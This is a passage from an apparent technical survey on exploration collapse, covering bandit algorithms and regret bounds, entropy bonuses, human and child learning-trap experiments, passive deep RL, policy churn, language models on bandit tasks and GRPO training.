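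The bonus has this size because of a standard inequality for averages of rewards between 0 and 1. By that inequality, the average of n trials falls short of the true value by more than √(2 ln t / n) with probability at most 1/t⁴. If UCB1 picks an inferior arm, at least one of three things must be true:

- The best arm's average is too low by more than its bonus.
- The inferior arm's average is too high by more than its bonus.
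- The inferior arm's bonus is more than half the gap Δ between the two true averages.

The first two are so improbable that they account for only a few trials over the whole run. The third is impossible once the rule has tried the inferior arm 8 ln T/Δ² times. Auer and colleagues conclude that regret after T rounds is at most

Σ 8 ln T/Δ_j + (1 + π²/3) · Σ Δ_j

where both sums run over the inferior arms. The learner needs to know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

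For the pair at 0.6 and 0.5, this bound is about 737 over 10,000 rounds. That is a weak guarantee, since always picking the worse arm would lose 1,000 and the greedy rule loses about 290 on average. By 30,000 rounds, though, the greedy rule's average loss has passed the bound. UCB1's actual loss is much smaller than its bound. If both averages exactly equaled their true values, the two indices would be equal after about 880 trials of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds, for a loss of about 88. UCB2, a more complicated rule by Auer and colleagues, can bring the leading term arbitrarily close to ln T/(2Δ²) trials, which is 50 ln T here and almost matches the Lai–Robbins minimum.

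Without the logarithm in its bonus, UCB1 would be one of the nearly greedy rules that Banihashem and colleagues proved to have linear regret.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling achieves a similar result through random draws instead of a fixed bonus. In each round, the learner draws a plausible average reward for every arm from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few trials has a wide range of plausible averages, so it sometimes gets a high draw even if its record is poor.

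Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior for each arm. After the unlucky opening, it picks the better arm in the next round with probability 1/6. If it tries the worse arm 100 times before trying the better arm again, and sees 50 successes, that probability rises to about 1/4. This is because the draws for the worse arm settle near 0.5, while the better arm keeps its wide range of plausible values.

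Agrawal and Goyal proved a regret bound of order Σ ln(TΔ_j²)/Δ_j for a version of Thompson sampling that draws from normal distributions, according to *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017). The designer must supply a prior, or at least a spread for the draws, that is wide enough to cover the true values.

A rule that uses randomness can still stop exploring. *Garbage In, Reward Out* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2019) studies a rule that draws random samples, with replacement, from each arm's own past rewards and picks the arm with the highest sample average. If an arm's only past reward is 0, every sample is also 0, so the rule may never pick that arm again. The paper proves that regret on two arms over T rounds is at least 0.5 · (1 − μ₁) · Δ · (T − 1), where μ₁ is the better arm's average and Δ is the gap between the two averages. For the pair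 at 0.6 and 0.5, that is about 200 over 10,000 rounds.

Kveton and colleagues' remedy is to add invented rewards to the record, equal numbers of ones and zeros, each time the learner receives a real reward. If one of each is added, an arm that has failed once has the record 0, 0, 1, and three random draws from it with replacement include at least one success with probability 0.70. They prove that regret then grows no faster than K · ln T/Δ, up to a constant factor, where Δ is the smallest gap.

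### Forced trials at a constant or shrinking rate

The simplest remedy is to pick an arm at random in a small share of rounds and act greedily in the rest. If there are two arms and 5 per cent of rounds are random, half the random choices go to the worse arm. These choices reduce the expected reward by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025 a round, or 25 over 10,000 rounds. A run that starts badly also loses reward before it recovers, since the random choices reach the better arm only once in 40 rounds on average.

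This rule makes permanent lock-in impossible and adds little regret over a run of this length. But the learner keeps making random choices after it has found the better arm, so regret grows linearly. Over a million rounds, the random choices add 2,500 to regret, whereas the Lai–Robbins minimum is about 68.

Auer and colleagues remove the linear cost by letting the share of random choices shrink in proportion to 1/t. In round t, their rule chooses at random with probability

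min(1, cK/(d²t))

where d is a number no larger than the smallest gap, and c is a constant greater than about 5. The probability of picking an inferior arm in round t is then at most of order c/(d²t), so regret grows logarithmically. For the two arms, with d = 0.1 and c = 6, the rule chooses completely at random for the first 1,200 rounds. Its random choices cost about 190 over 10,000 rounds, far more than the constant 5 per cent, but only about 460 over a million. The shrinking rate becomes cheaper after roughly 140,000 rounds.

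The designer must know a lower bound on the gap to choose these constants. If the constant in a 1/t rate is too small, the policy still tries every arm infinitely often, but may do so too rarely to correct an error within a realistic run. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that when a schedule guarantees each arm a probability of at least 1/t, for any small α, its regret can grow as fast as T^(1−α) on some problems.

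Auer and colleagues simulated each rule 100 times for 100,000 rounds on seven problems, including one whose two arms had mean rewards of 0.55 and 0.45. The shrinking random rule nearly always did best when they gave it the true gap and tuned c for each problem. But no single c worked reasonably well on all seven, and performance dropped sharply when c was poorly chosen. An optimistic rule that also used the observed variance of the rewards did about as well in most cases without such tuning, though they couldn't prove a regret bound for it.

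### A fixed number of initial trials

Designers sometimes force a few trials of every arm at the start and none later. Kveton and colleagues show that this doesn't save the resampling rule. With k initial trials of each arm, its regret is still at least

0.5 · (1 − μ₁)^k · Δ · (T − k)

which is linear in T for every fixed k. The bound is tiny for large k. With ten initial trials of each arm, it is only about 0.05 over 10,000 rounds, because it counts only the runs in which all ten trials of the better arm fail. The real danger is greater, since a learner can also go wrong when the better arm merely does worse than expected.

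A learner can try each arm 275 times and then commit to the one with the higher average. On the pair at 0.6 and 0.5, it loses about 28 during the initial trials and has about a 0.9 per cent chance of committing to the worse arm. Its total expected loss over 10,000 rounds is about 36. This is less than the 45 that the Lai–Robbins formula gives, which is possible because their theorem describes the long run and the designer here has tuned the rule to a known gap and number of rounds. With the same 275 trials of each arm, the expected loss over a million rounds is about 900. To keep regret logarithmic, the number of initial trials must grow with ln T.

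### A minimum probability for policy gradient

Forced trials can also repair natural policy gradient, the update that divides each step by the sampled action's probability and can lock in permanently. Chung and colleagues separate the policy being trained from the rule that picks the actions. The sampling rule gives every action a probability of at least ε_t in round t, and the update divides by the sampling probability instead of the policy's own. They prove that the policy converges in probability to the best arm if

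t · ε_t² → ∞

The result holds for random rewards within a fixed range, provided there is a single best arm. It holds for any bounded baseline, including the negative baselines that cause committal updates.

In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, the policy picked the worse arm for ever in 64 per cent of runs. If the sampling rule gives the better arm a probability of 0.05 even when the policy's own probability for it is near zero, then in 20 rounds the learner pulls the worse arm 19 times on average and the better arm once. Each pull of the worse arm lowers θ by about 1.05, and the pull of the better arm raises it by 2/0.05 = 40, so θ rises by about 20 on average. The chance of not pulling the better arm for 100 rounds in a row is only 0.6 per cent.

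A minimum that is constant or shrinks like 1/t^0.4 satisfies the condition. One that shrinks like 1/t does not, so the theorem requires more forced trials than Auer and colleagues' rule makes. At the boundary rate of 1/√t, the forced trials of an inferior arm add up to about 200 in 10,000 rounds and 2,000 in a million. Chung and colleagues show that the condition is sufficient, but not that a faster decrease would fail.

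### What an entropy bonus optimises

With an entropy bonus, the policy no longer maximises its average reward alone. The objective becomes

Σ_a π(a) · r(a) + τ · H(π)

where r(a) is the average reward of action a, H(π) is the policy entropy, and τ is a positive number, often called the temperature, that sets the weight of the bonus. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must leave the objective unchanged. Each action's contribution at the margin is r(a) − τ ln π(a), apart from a constant, so this quantity must be the same for all actions. Solving for π(a) gives

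π(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/τ)

This policy gives every action a positive probability, even when the learner knows the rewards exactly. The table shows the result for the arms with averages of 0.6 and 0.5.

| τ | Probability of the better arm | Loss over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 119 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 269 |

At τ = 0.1, a learner that exactly maximises its objective loses almost as much as the greedy rule does on average. The bias grows with the number of alternatives. If there were 100 arms at 0.5 instead of one, the learner would choose the better arm only about 7 per cent of the time at τ = 0.05. Chung and colleagues note that an entropy bonus may prevent convergence to a worse policy, but it also prevents full convergence to the best one.

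The bonus does provably speed up training. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that, with an entropy bonus, softmax policy gradient approaches the biased optimum described above exponentially fast, instead of at the usual rate of 1/t. Their proof assumes exact gradients, which contain the rewards of all actions, including those the policy hardly ever takes. A learner with that information cannot suffer exploration collapse, so the result explains faster optimisation but has little bearing on missing data.

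### How much an entropy bonus helps a policy that is already stuck

When a policy learns from its own samples, an entropy bonus raises the probability of a neglected action only slowly. With two arms, the bonus shifts the log of the odds between them by an amount proportional to

p · (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/p)

where p is the neglected arm's probability. This is 0.20 when p is 0.1, but only 0.0009 when p is 0.0001. The ordinary reward update shrinks with p as well, so the bonus can still balance it, and that balance sets a lower limit on p.

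The limit can be too low to matter. In the earlier example with a step size of 10 and no baseline, one early success of the worse arm made the odds against the better arm 22,000 to 1. Suppose the learner adds an entropy bonus with τ = 0.05. While it samples only the worse arm, whose average reward is 0.5, the reward updates and the bonus balance when τ times the log of the odds equals 0.5. The log of the odds is then 10, the same value it had after the early success.

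The odds therefore stay at about 22,000 to 1 instead of lengthening. With the bonus, the chance that the policy has still not tried the better arm is about 63 per cent after 10,000 rounds, compared with 84 per cent without it. After a million rounds, the chance is practically zero with the bonus and 54 per cent without it. The bonus ends the very long waits, but most of the stuck runs would still be in practical lock-in at 10,000 rounds.

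### Spreading choices without regard to what is unknown

Neither entropy nor the formula for the optimal policy includes how many times the learner has tried an action. An entropy bonus therefore treats an action with a low estimate after 1,000 trials the same as one with that estimate after a single trial. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this "undirected exploration".

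Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show where this leads for Boltzmann exploration, which picks each arm with a probability proportional to exp(average so far/τ). This is the entropy-optimal policy with estimates in place of true averages, and designers usually lower τ over time to remove the bias. Two requirements then conflict:

- To keep regret logarithmic, τ must eventually fall about as fast as Δ/ln t, even if the learner knows the averages exactly.
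- If τ is below 1/(2 ln t) from the start, regret is linear on some problems.

With a gap of 0.1, the schedule τ = 0.1/ln t meets the first requirement but not the second. Suppose the worse arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the better arm gives 0 on its first trial. The learner then tries the better arm in round t with probability at most 1/t⁵. These probabilities add up to less than 0.01 from round 3 onwards, so the learner almost certainly never tries the better arm again.

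A designer can avoid the conflict by holding τ constant for an initial period. In Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' proof, the length of that period depends on the gap and the length of the run, and for these two arms it would be about 80,000 rounds, when the run is only 10,000. Their better solution adds a random amount, scaled by 1/√n, to each arm's average, so that arms with fewer trials receive more randomness. Regret is then at most of order K · ln² T/Δ, and the designer does not need to know the gap or the length of the run.

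*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) gives an example in which a learner has N actions and knows the reward of all but one. The first action has a reward of 1, the unknown one has a reward of either 2 or −2 with equal probability, and the others have rewards slightly below 1. Trying the unknown action once reveals which reward it has. If the reward is −2, the learner gets 3 less than it would from the first action, so trying the unknown action immediately has an expected regret of 1.5, compared with 2 for Thompson sampling.

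A learner with an entropy bonus estimates an expected reward of 0 for the unknown action and nearly 1 for all the others. With 100 actions and a temperature of τ = 0.1, it tries the unknown action about once in two million rounds. Raising τ helps only up to a point, because even completely random choices reach that action once in 100 rounds. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that regret grows in proportion to N at the best temperature and typically grows exponentially at others.

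They also show that their algorithm, K-learning, repairs the method with a small change. It keeps the softmax form but gives each estimate a bonus that shrinks as trials accumulate, and it sets the temperature by an explicit schedule. Its expected regret in the example is at most 2.2, however many actions there are.

### A chain of correct steps

Undirected randomness does worst when a reward comes only after a long sequence of correct actions. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an N-by-N grid. Each attempt starts in the top left corner and lasts N steps. At every step, the learner drops one row and moves left or right. It reaches a chest in the bottom right corner only if it moves right every time, and the chest contains either a reward of 1 or a penalty of 1. Each move right subtracts 0.01/N from its reward. At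 first, the learner doesn't know which of its two actions moves it right in each cell.

With N = 20, a learner that flips a coin at each step reaches the chest with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. Each attempt has 20 steps, so the learner needs about 21 million steps on average to reach the chest once. No entropy bonus can improve on this before the first success, because a coin flip already has the highest possible entropy. The small penalty for moving right pushes the policy toward moving left, which makes success slightly less likely.

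An optimistic learner assumes that the chest contains the reward until it finds out otherwise. It plans backwards from the chest, so it assigns a high value to every cell on the path and moves right wherever it knows how. On each attempt, it learns the correct action in at least one more cell, so it reaches the chest within 20 attempts, even if its first guesses are wrong.

Thompson sampling also works here if the learner draws one complete set of plausible values before each attempt and follows it to the end, since a fresh draw at each step would break up the sequence. About half the draws put a reward in the chest, so Osband and colleagues expect the learner to find the best policy within 2N attempts, or 40 in this case.

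Applying a bandit rule separately in each cell fails. Once the learner knows which action means "right" in the first cell, moving right there slightly reduces its reward and teaches it nothing new about that cell, so it stops moving right. The move is valuable because of what the learner could find out many steps later. Osband and colleagues call exploration that takes this into account "deep exploration".

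O'Donoghue and colleagues tested soft Q-learning, an entropy-based method, on such grids alongside Thompson sampling and K-learning. Soft Q-learning needed steeply more attempts as the grids grew, while the other two methods could handle large grids. They found the same pattern when they replaced the tables of values with neural networks, using groups of 20 networks to represent the learner's uncertainty. They add that entropy-based methods can perform extremely well on tasks where exploration is not the main difficulty.

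Optimism is harder to apply to large problems because it needs a measure of uncertainty that covers whole sequences of actions. Osband and colleagues call designing practical optimistic algorithms at realistic scale an open challenge. Random choices and entropy bonuses need no such measure, which helps explain why designers use them so widely.

The table shows what has been proved about each remedy. The bandit results are for problems with a fixed number of arms, constant average rewards and a single best arm.

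| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it costs | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism (UCB1) | Logarithmic regret on every problem | Up to 8 ln T/Δ² trials of each inferior arm, plus a constant | The range of the rewards |
| Thompson sampling | Logarithmic regret | Similar, with a constant that depends on the version | A prior or a suitable spread for the draws |
| Constant share of random choices | No permanent lock-in | A fixed loss per round for ever | Nothing |
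| Random choices shrinking like 1/t | Logarithmic regret if the constant is large enough | Many random choices early in the run | A lower limit on the gap |
| Fixed number of initial trials | A low risk of error, but regret is still linear | The initial trials, plus a permanent loss in some runs | The gap and the length of the run, to choose the number well |
| Minimum probability in natural policy gradient | Convergence in probability to the best arm | More than about √T forced trials of each inferior arm | The sampling probability of each action |
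| Entropy bonus with constant τ | With exact gradients, fast convergence to a biased policy | A loss per round that depends on τ and the gaps | The scale of the rewards, to choose τ |
| Optimism over whole sequences | In the chain, success within N attempts | Planning that is hard to carry out in large problems | Which outcomes are still plausible |

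## Controlled experiments with people, game-playing programs and language models

The proofs so far describe learners that follow an exact rule. People, neural networks and language models do not, so researchers have used tasks with known answers to test whether they also stop collecting the evidence they need. In some experiments the researchers chose the evidence themselves, which helps show whether a learner fails because it saw too little or because it learned badly from what it saw.

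### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) use the phrase "hot stove effect" in explaining why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. Their explanation requires only a learner that repeats what has gone well and so restricts its own information, whereas the usual explanation assumes a trait such as a dislike of uncertainty.

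A small calculation shows how this produces a bias against options with variable outcomes. Suppose a learner can choose a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.5 or a risky one that gives 1 or 0 with equal probability. It starts with the risky option and switches permanently to the safe one as soon as the risky option's average falls below 0.5. Both options have the same expected reward, but about 75 per cent of learners leave the risky one within ten trials, and 92 per cent within a hundred. If the risky option gives 1 with probability 0.55, it is the better choice, but 82 per cent of learners eventually leave it.

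The learners in this example are not risk-averse, although anyone who saw only their choices would think they were. One trial reveals the safe option's exact value, so an unlucky result can't lead them to underestimate it.

The bias arises even when learners don't drop an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who only sample an option less when they think it is inferior. For example, a learner might try the risky option once, then nine more times after a success but only once more after a failure. If the option pays 1 or 0 with equal probability and learners estimate its value by averaging the payoffs they see, their mean estimate is 0.55 after an initial success and 0.25 after an initial failure. Across all learners, the mean estimate is 0.40, below the true value of 0.5.

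### Good beans that people avoid

*Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) reports experiments with a computer game in which people learn about unfamiliar objects by trying them. Fazio's page *BeanFest* describes the objects as beans that range from circular to oblong and have one to ten speckles. Some types, such as circular beans with few speckles, give a good outcome when the player selects them, and others give a bad one. A player who doesn't select a bean avoids the risk of a bad outcome but doesn't find out whether the bean was good or bad.

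Fazio and colleagues found that players learned the bad beans better than the good ones. As with the greedy rule, underestimates lasted longer than overestimates, because players avoided good beans that they mistook for bad ones. Players also extended this error to new types of bean, which they tended to treat as bad.

The difference in how well players learned about good and bad beans disappeared only when the game also told them about the beans they had avoided. Several changes intended to make people select more beans did not remove it. If the difference arose only because bad outcomes are more memorable than good ones, regardless of what players choose, it should have survived the added feedback.

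### A trap that needs no bad luck

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) describe a "learning trap" that arises from selective attention. In their task, people repeatedly decide whether to open packages. Opening a package that is both blue and square yields -1, opening any other package yields +1, and leaving a package closed yields nothing.

Someone who opens a blue square package and loses 1 may conclude that all blue packages are bad. They then leave the blue round ones closed too, although each would have earned 1. The packages they do open all pay as expected, so they see nothing that contradicts the false rule. If the four combinations are equally common, a person following this rule earns two-thirds of the available reward. The outcomes contain no randomness, so the mistake comes entirely from generalising too far and then not checking.

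Rich and Gureckis used computer simulations to identify which properties of a learner and its surroundings create the trap, and then tested people in a series of experiments. People reliably fell into it, even with several interventions that should in theory have helped. Most people who saw the outcomes of only the packages they opened chose as if only one feature mattered, while most who saw the outcome of every package took both features into account.

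### Children and adults

Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, adapted this task for young children and measured what people explored as well as what they concluded. The objects were 16 blocks, each black or white with spots or stripes. Three of the four combinations made a machine show a happy face and earned the participant one star. The fourth, such as white stripes, made it show a sad face and lost the participant two stars. Participants started with four stars and decided for each block whether to put it on the machine or put it away. If they put it away, their star count stayed the same and they didn't see how the machine would respond.

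In the first study, 42 adults took part online. They learned to avoid the losing blocks, but they tried only 59 per cent of the winning ones, and this share did not rise during the game. Afterwards, only 10 per cent classified all four types of block correctly, while 69 per cent classified them by pattern or colour alone and 21 per cent gave other answers. The adults ended with an average of 9.6 stars. A player who followed the true rule throughout would have ended with 16, and one who followed a single-feature rule would have ended with 12.

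In the second study, Liquin and Gopnik tested 64 children aged four to seven, who tried 84 per cent of the winning blocks. Seventy per cent of the children then gave the right rule. This figure is hard to compare with the adults' 10 per cent because the researchers had excluded 31 other children whose answers contradicted what they had seen. In the third study, they dropped this exclusion and compared 64 new children with 45 new adults. Four- and five-year-olds tried 89 per cent of the winning blocks, six- and seven-year-olds 77 per cent, and adults 70 per cent. The odds of giving the true rule instead of a single-feature rule were about ten times as high for the younger children as for adults, and about three times as high for the older children.

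To test whether different initial expectations about the blocks could explain the age difference in choices, Liquin and Gopnik asked participants to predict whether each of the first four blocks would win. They found no evidence that the predictions differed with age. Participants of all ages almost always tried a block that they expected to win. When they expected a loss, the probability that they still tried the block was about 76 per cent for the younger children, 29 per cent for the older children and 6 per cent for adults. Nearly all the children had correctly answered a question about the penalty, so ignorance of it does not explain their choices.

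The fourth study involved 64 children aged four and five and 70 adults. The experimenters decided which blocks to test, so that each age group could see evidence like the other's. The table shows how many participants gave the true rule.

| Evidence shown | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| All four types of block, as a child would typically choose | 59% | 43% |
| Three types of block, as an adult would typically choose | 16% | 6% |

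Liquin and Gopnik found no sign that the two age groups responded differently to the same evidence. Observations of only three types fit both the true rule and a single-feature rule. Those who chose the simpler rule did so because they lacked the observation that would have refuted it, not because they reasoned badly.

The children learned better than the adults but did not earn more stars. In the third study, the younger children ended with 8.8 on average, the older ones with 10.5 and the adults with 11.2. The adults' caution may have been sensible in so short a game. Suppose k blocks of an untested type remain, and a player thinks they win with probability p. If the player tries one and the type is a losing one, the player loses two stars and can avoid the rest. If it is a winning one, the player gains k stars in total. Trying a block is worthwhile only if p is above 2/(k + 2), which is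 one-third with four blocks left and two-thirds with one left.

An adult who was fairly sure that an untested type would lose was therefore in much the same position as the optimal agent that stops after one failure. The false rule would do more harm in a longer game, where a player can benefit from each correct discovery many more times. The children's advantage was also limited, since they were not reliably better than adults at classifying similar blocks in a new colour.

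### Networks that train on another network's games

The people in the fourth study learned about as well from evidence that someone else had selected as from evidence they had selected themselves, but neural networks that play video games often learn less well from data they did not select.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, based their design on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled the movements that produced it. Only that animal developed adequate vision. Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the animals with two copies of Double DQN, a game-playing program whose network estimates the future reward from each possible action based on the screen image. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally takes a random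 one, and trains on samples from its last million steps.

Two networks learned to play each game, but only the active network chose the moves. The passive network started from different random settings and trained on exactly the same data in the same order. Across 57 Atari games, the passive network generally played much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks rated different actions highest in an average of more than 75 per cent of the situations the active one encountered. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated the value of some actions.

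Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the passive network's poor play to actions that the active network rarely takes. The data contain little about these actions, so the passive network has to extrapolate from other cases and overestimates the value of some of them. In test games it takes the overestimated actions and does badly, but the results never enter its training data. An active network would correct the same overestimate by taking the action and training on the result.

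A second experiment removed the difference in starting points. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one network until it played well, then copied it. They froze the original, let it keep playing, and trained the copy further on those games. The copy was learning from data that its own initial policy had produced, but its performance still fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

They then varied the conditions one at a time to find the cause:

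- **Training targets.** The program trains partly towards its own earlier estimates, which could amplify errors. Giving the passive network the active one's targets narrowed the gap only slightly.
- **Amount of training.** Extra updates on the same data made the passive network worse, so too little training was not the problem.
- **Random actions.** When the active network took more random actions, the passive one came closer to its level.
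- **Shared layers.** When the passive network borrowed all but its last layer from the active one, it played equally well.
- **Own data.** When 10 to 20 per cent of the passive network's training data came from its own games, the gap shrank substantially. A half-and-half mixture eliminated it.

The last result is direct evidence that a learner's own choices can correct its errors as well as preserve them. Passive learning can still succeed, however. Ostrovski and colleagues note that Agarwal and others obtained strong results by training on the complete record of 200 million steps, which covers many more actions than the latest million. Most of the detailed tests used only four games and one family of algorithms, but Ostrovski and colleagues offer a broader working conjecture that this kind of learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data.

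### Exploration by accident

Training a network on one situation also changes its estimates for others, so a program that always takes its preferred action may still explore. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in two game-playing programs on 15 Atari games. In a typical run, a single training update changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of situations. In an informal survey of more than 50 specialists, the median guess was that a change of that size would take 1,000 updates.

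Most of this change, which Schaul and colleagues call "policy churn", does not improve play. In the game Pong, each update late in training still changed the preferred action in about 5 per cent of situations, although performance had levelled off. Over a full training run of ten million updates, the preferred action in an average situation changes about a million times.

One experiment compared four versions of Double DQN to measure how churn, the rapid change in a program's preferred moves as its network is updated, affects exploration. The standard version took a random action 1 per cent of the time. A second version took none after the first 2 per cent of training, and in many games it did about as well. A third version kept the random actions but chose its moves with an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, or about 7,500 updates. This removed much of the churn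 and sometimes reduced performance. The fourth version had neither random actions nor rapid churn, and its performance collapsed in most games.

The greedy rule for unrelated arms is a poor model of a greedy program with a large network. The rule never revises its estimate of an arm it has dropped, but training on other situations keeps changing the network's estimates, so a rejected action may soon be ranked highest. Much less of this churn would be enough, because a copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit.

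Churn also explores differently from random trials. A changed network may rank the same new action highest for many steps in a row, while the next greedy move usually undoes a random one. But Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favour actions whose estimates are already close to the best. It may therefore help little with actions that have very low estimates, where exploration collapse does the most harm. They add that random actions may then be necessary to get the program unstuck.

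Schaul and colleagues repeated the experiment with a copied network and a frozen player, and found that the copy's preferences kept changing just as fast on fixed data. Each update used only 32 recorded steps but altered choices in many other situations. They suggest this partly explains the passive networks' collapse, since the copy's altered choices never produced new data that could correct them. When they trained only a linear layer, the preferences changed much less.

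### Language models on bandit tasks

Researchers now use bandit problems to test language models as decision-makers. According to *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), these benchmarks are meant to show when a suitable prompt is enough and when a model needs an explicit bandit algorithm. In the basic test, the prompt describes the arms and lists every choice and reward so far, and the model names its next choice. Its parameters do not change during the game, so it can learn only from this record.

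Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) posed the question in the title of their paper, *Can large language models explore in-context?* According to *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that language models do not explore reliably. Schmied and colleagues then studied why, using the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model that Google released in 2024. These models are much smaller and older than the strongest current ones, so the results cannot show how current models would behave.

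The researchers averaged results over 64 games of 50 rounds each. With ten arms labelled by colour, the smallest model tried 4 arms on average and the other two 6.5. The models tried nearly all of their new arms in the first ten rounds, then kept to the best one they had found. When the researchers told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms.

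The labels also mattered. The table shows the share of arms the 27-billion-parameter model tried when it could reason first, next to the share expected from random choice.

| Chooser and labels | 10 arms | 20 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, colours | 65% | 45% |
| Gemma 2 27B, numbers | almost 90% | 60% |
| Random choice | over 99% | 92% |

Low coverage did not always reduce reward much. The arms' average rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best of ten arms averages about 0.91, and the best of 6.5 arms picked at random about 0.87. A model that always found the best arm it had tried would lose only about 0.04 a round by ignoring the others. The smallest model, which tried four arms, would lose 0.11. With 20 arms, trying each one once takes 20 of the 50 rounds. In that setting the two larger models had lower regret than UCB, the optimistic rule that Schmied and colleagues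 used as their standard. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run, which ended before UCB could benefit from its early trials.

The smallest model also tended to copy repeated choices regardless of their reward. Schmied and colleagues took a short record of random choices and repeated its last entry up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model then chose the repeated arm in 96 per cent of cases, although the record contained a better one. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in only 14 per cent, but mostly picked the best arm already tried. Both habits keep a model from trying new arms. Schmied and colleagues attribute the copying to the models' original training on text.

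### Stating the rule and acting on it

A model might fail to explore because it cannot work out that it should. To test this, Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write down the UCB rule, calculate the score of every arm, and act on the scores. They counted the reasoning as correct if the arm the model scored highest was the one with the highest true score. The reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time.

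Even when its reasoning was correct, the model chose the arm with the highest score only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases it made the greedy choice, the highest-scoring arm among those already tried. Elsewhere the paper reports 64 per cent for greedy choices and 89 per cent for correct reasoning. In one example, the model wrote that the untried buttons had an infinite score and that it would explore them later, but then picked the button with the best record.

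Correct written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model will explore. The test does not show what in the model causes the mismatch between its reasoning and its choices. It also covers only one model and one rule, UCB. Because UCB gives every untried arm an infinite score, a model that waited a few rounds before trying those arms would be marked wrong in each of those rounds.

### Fine-tuning, forced trials and bonuses

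Schmied and colleagues next trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning and choices. Training ran for 30,000 updates on a pool of 512 bandit problems, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Regret fell for both models. In the smallest one, the share of arms it tried fell at first, then rose to 12 percentage points above its starting level. Training on self-chosen data thus increased exploration here, though the models still explored less than UCB.

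They also tested several remedies on problems with ten arms, and making the model try every arm once at the start helped most. With this change alone, the 27-billion-parameter model almost matched UCB, which suggests that it could choose well when it had results to compare.

Random choices in 10 per cent of rounds were less useful than trying every arm at the start, and other rates did no better. Five random choices in 50 rounds seldom reach every arm the model would otherwise miss. If it would leave 3.5 arms untried on average, they would reach only about 1.4 of those. Trying every arm at the start reaches them all within ten rounds.

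A third remedy gave the model an extra reward of 1 during training whenever it chose an arm for the first time in a game. This raised the share of arms tried from 50 to 70 per cent and reduced regret. On the original reward scale, the bonus is larger than any difference between two arms' averages, so a new arm becomes the best choice even for a model that considers only the next reward. But the bonus covers only the first trial of each arm, and because the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the best arm often does badly on that trial. Any fixed number of initial trials has the same weakness.

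Training on demonstrations worked better than training on the models' own experience. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest model to imitate 32,000 games played by UCB, and its regret became comparable to UCB's. Unlike learning from experience, imitation requires someone who already has a good exploration rule and a task on which to run it. All these trials were short, and the researchers repeated each training run only three times.

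### When supplied evidence is enough

The people and the language models mostly reached better conclusions once they had the missing evidence, so their main difficulty was collecting it. Adults who saw all four types of block gave the true rule about seven times as often as those who saw three, and the largest Gemma model chose well after trying every arm. The passive networks, however, failed even with data from which another network had learned to play well.

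Much of this difference comes from the size of the task. An experimenter can show someone all four types of block, and a prompt can list results for all ten arms. No record of a video game can cover every action on every possible screen, so a network has to estimate many values and needs its own trials to correct the overestimates. The people and language models did worse mainly because they had rated some options too low or never tried them.

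The groups also differ in how much deliberate exploration they need. A network in training changes its preferences so often that random actions may add little. The language models had fixed parameters during each game, and Schmied and colleagues set them to always give their most probable answer, so no similar changes could move them off an early favourite. Encouraging exploration had mixed results. A bonus for new arms made the language models explore more, but Fazio and colleagues' attempts to get people to try more beans did not remove their bias against the good ones.

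## Entropy loss measured in reasoning models under training

Schmied and colleagues trained language models on simple bandit games. Developers train reasoning models in much the same way, but on math and programming problems, where nobody can list the possible solutions or make the model try each one. Researchers therefore track policy entropy to see how far a model has narrowed its choices.

### Group-relative scoring

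Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers, which an automatic checker scores. The checker may compare a final number with the known solution, or run a program against a set of tests. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), repeats four steps:

1. The model samples a group of answers to the same problem, often eight or 16.
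2. The checker gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The update raises the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in answers with a positive advantage, and lowers it in answers with a negative one.

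If one of eight answers is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If seven of the eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare right answer, but only if the model samples it.

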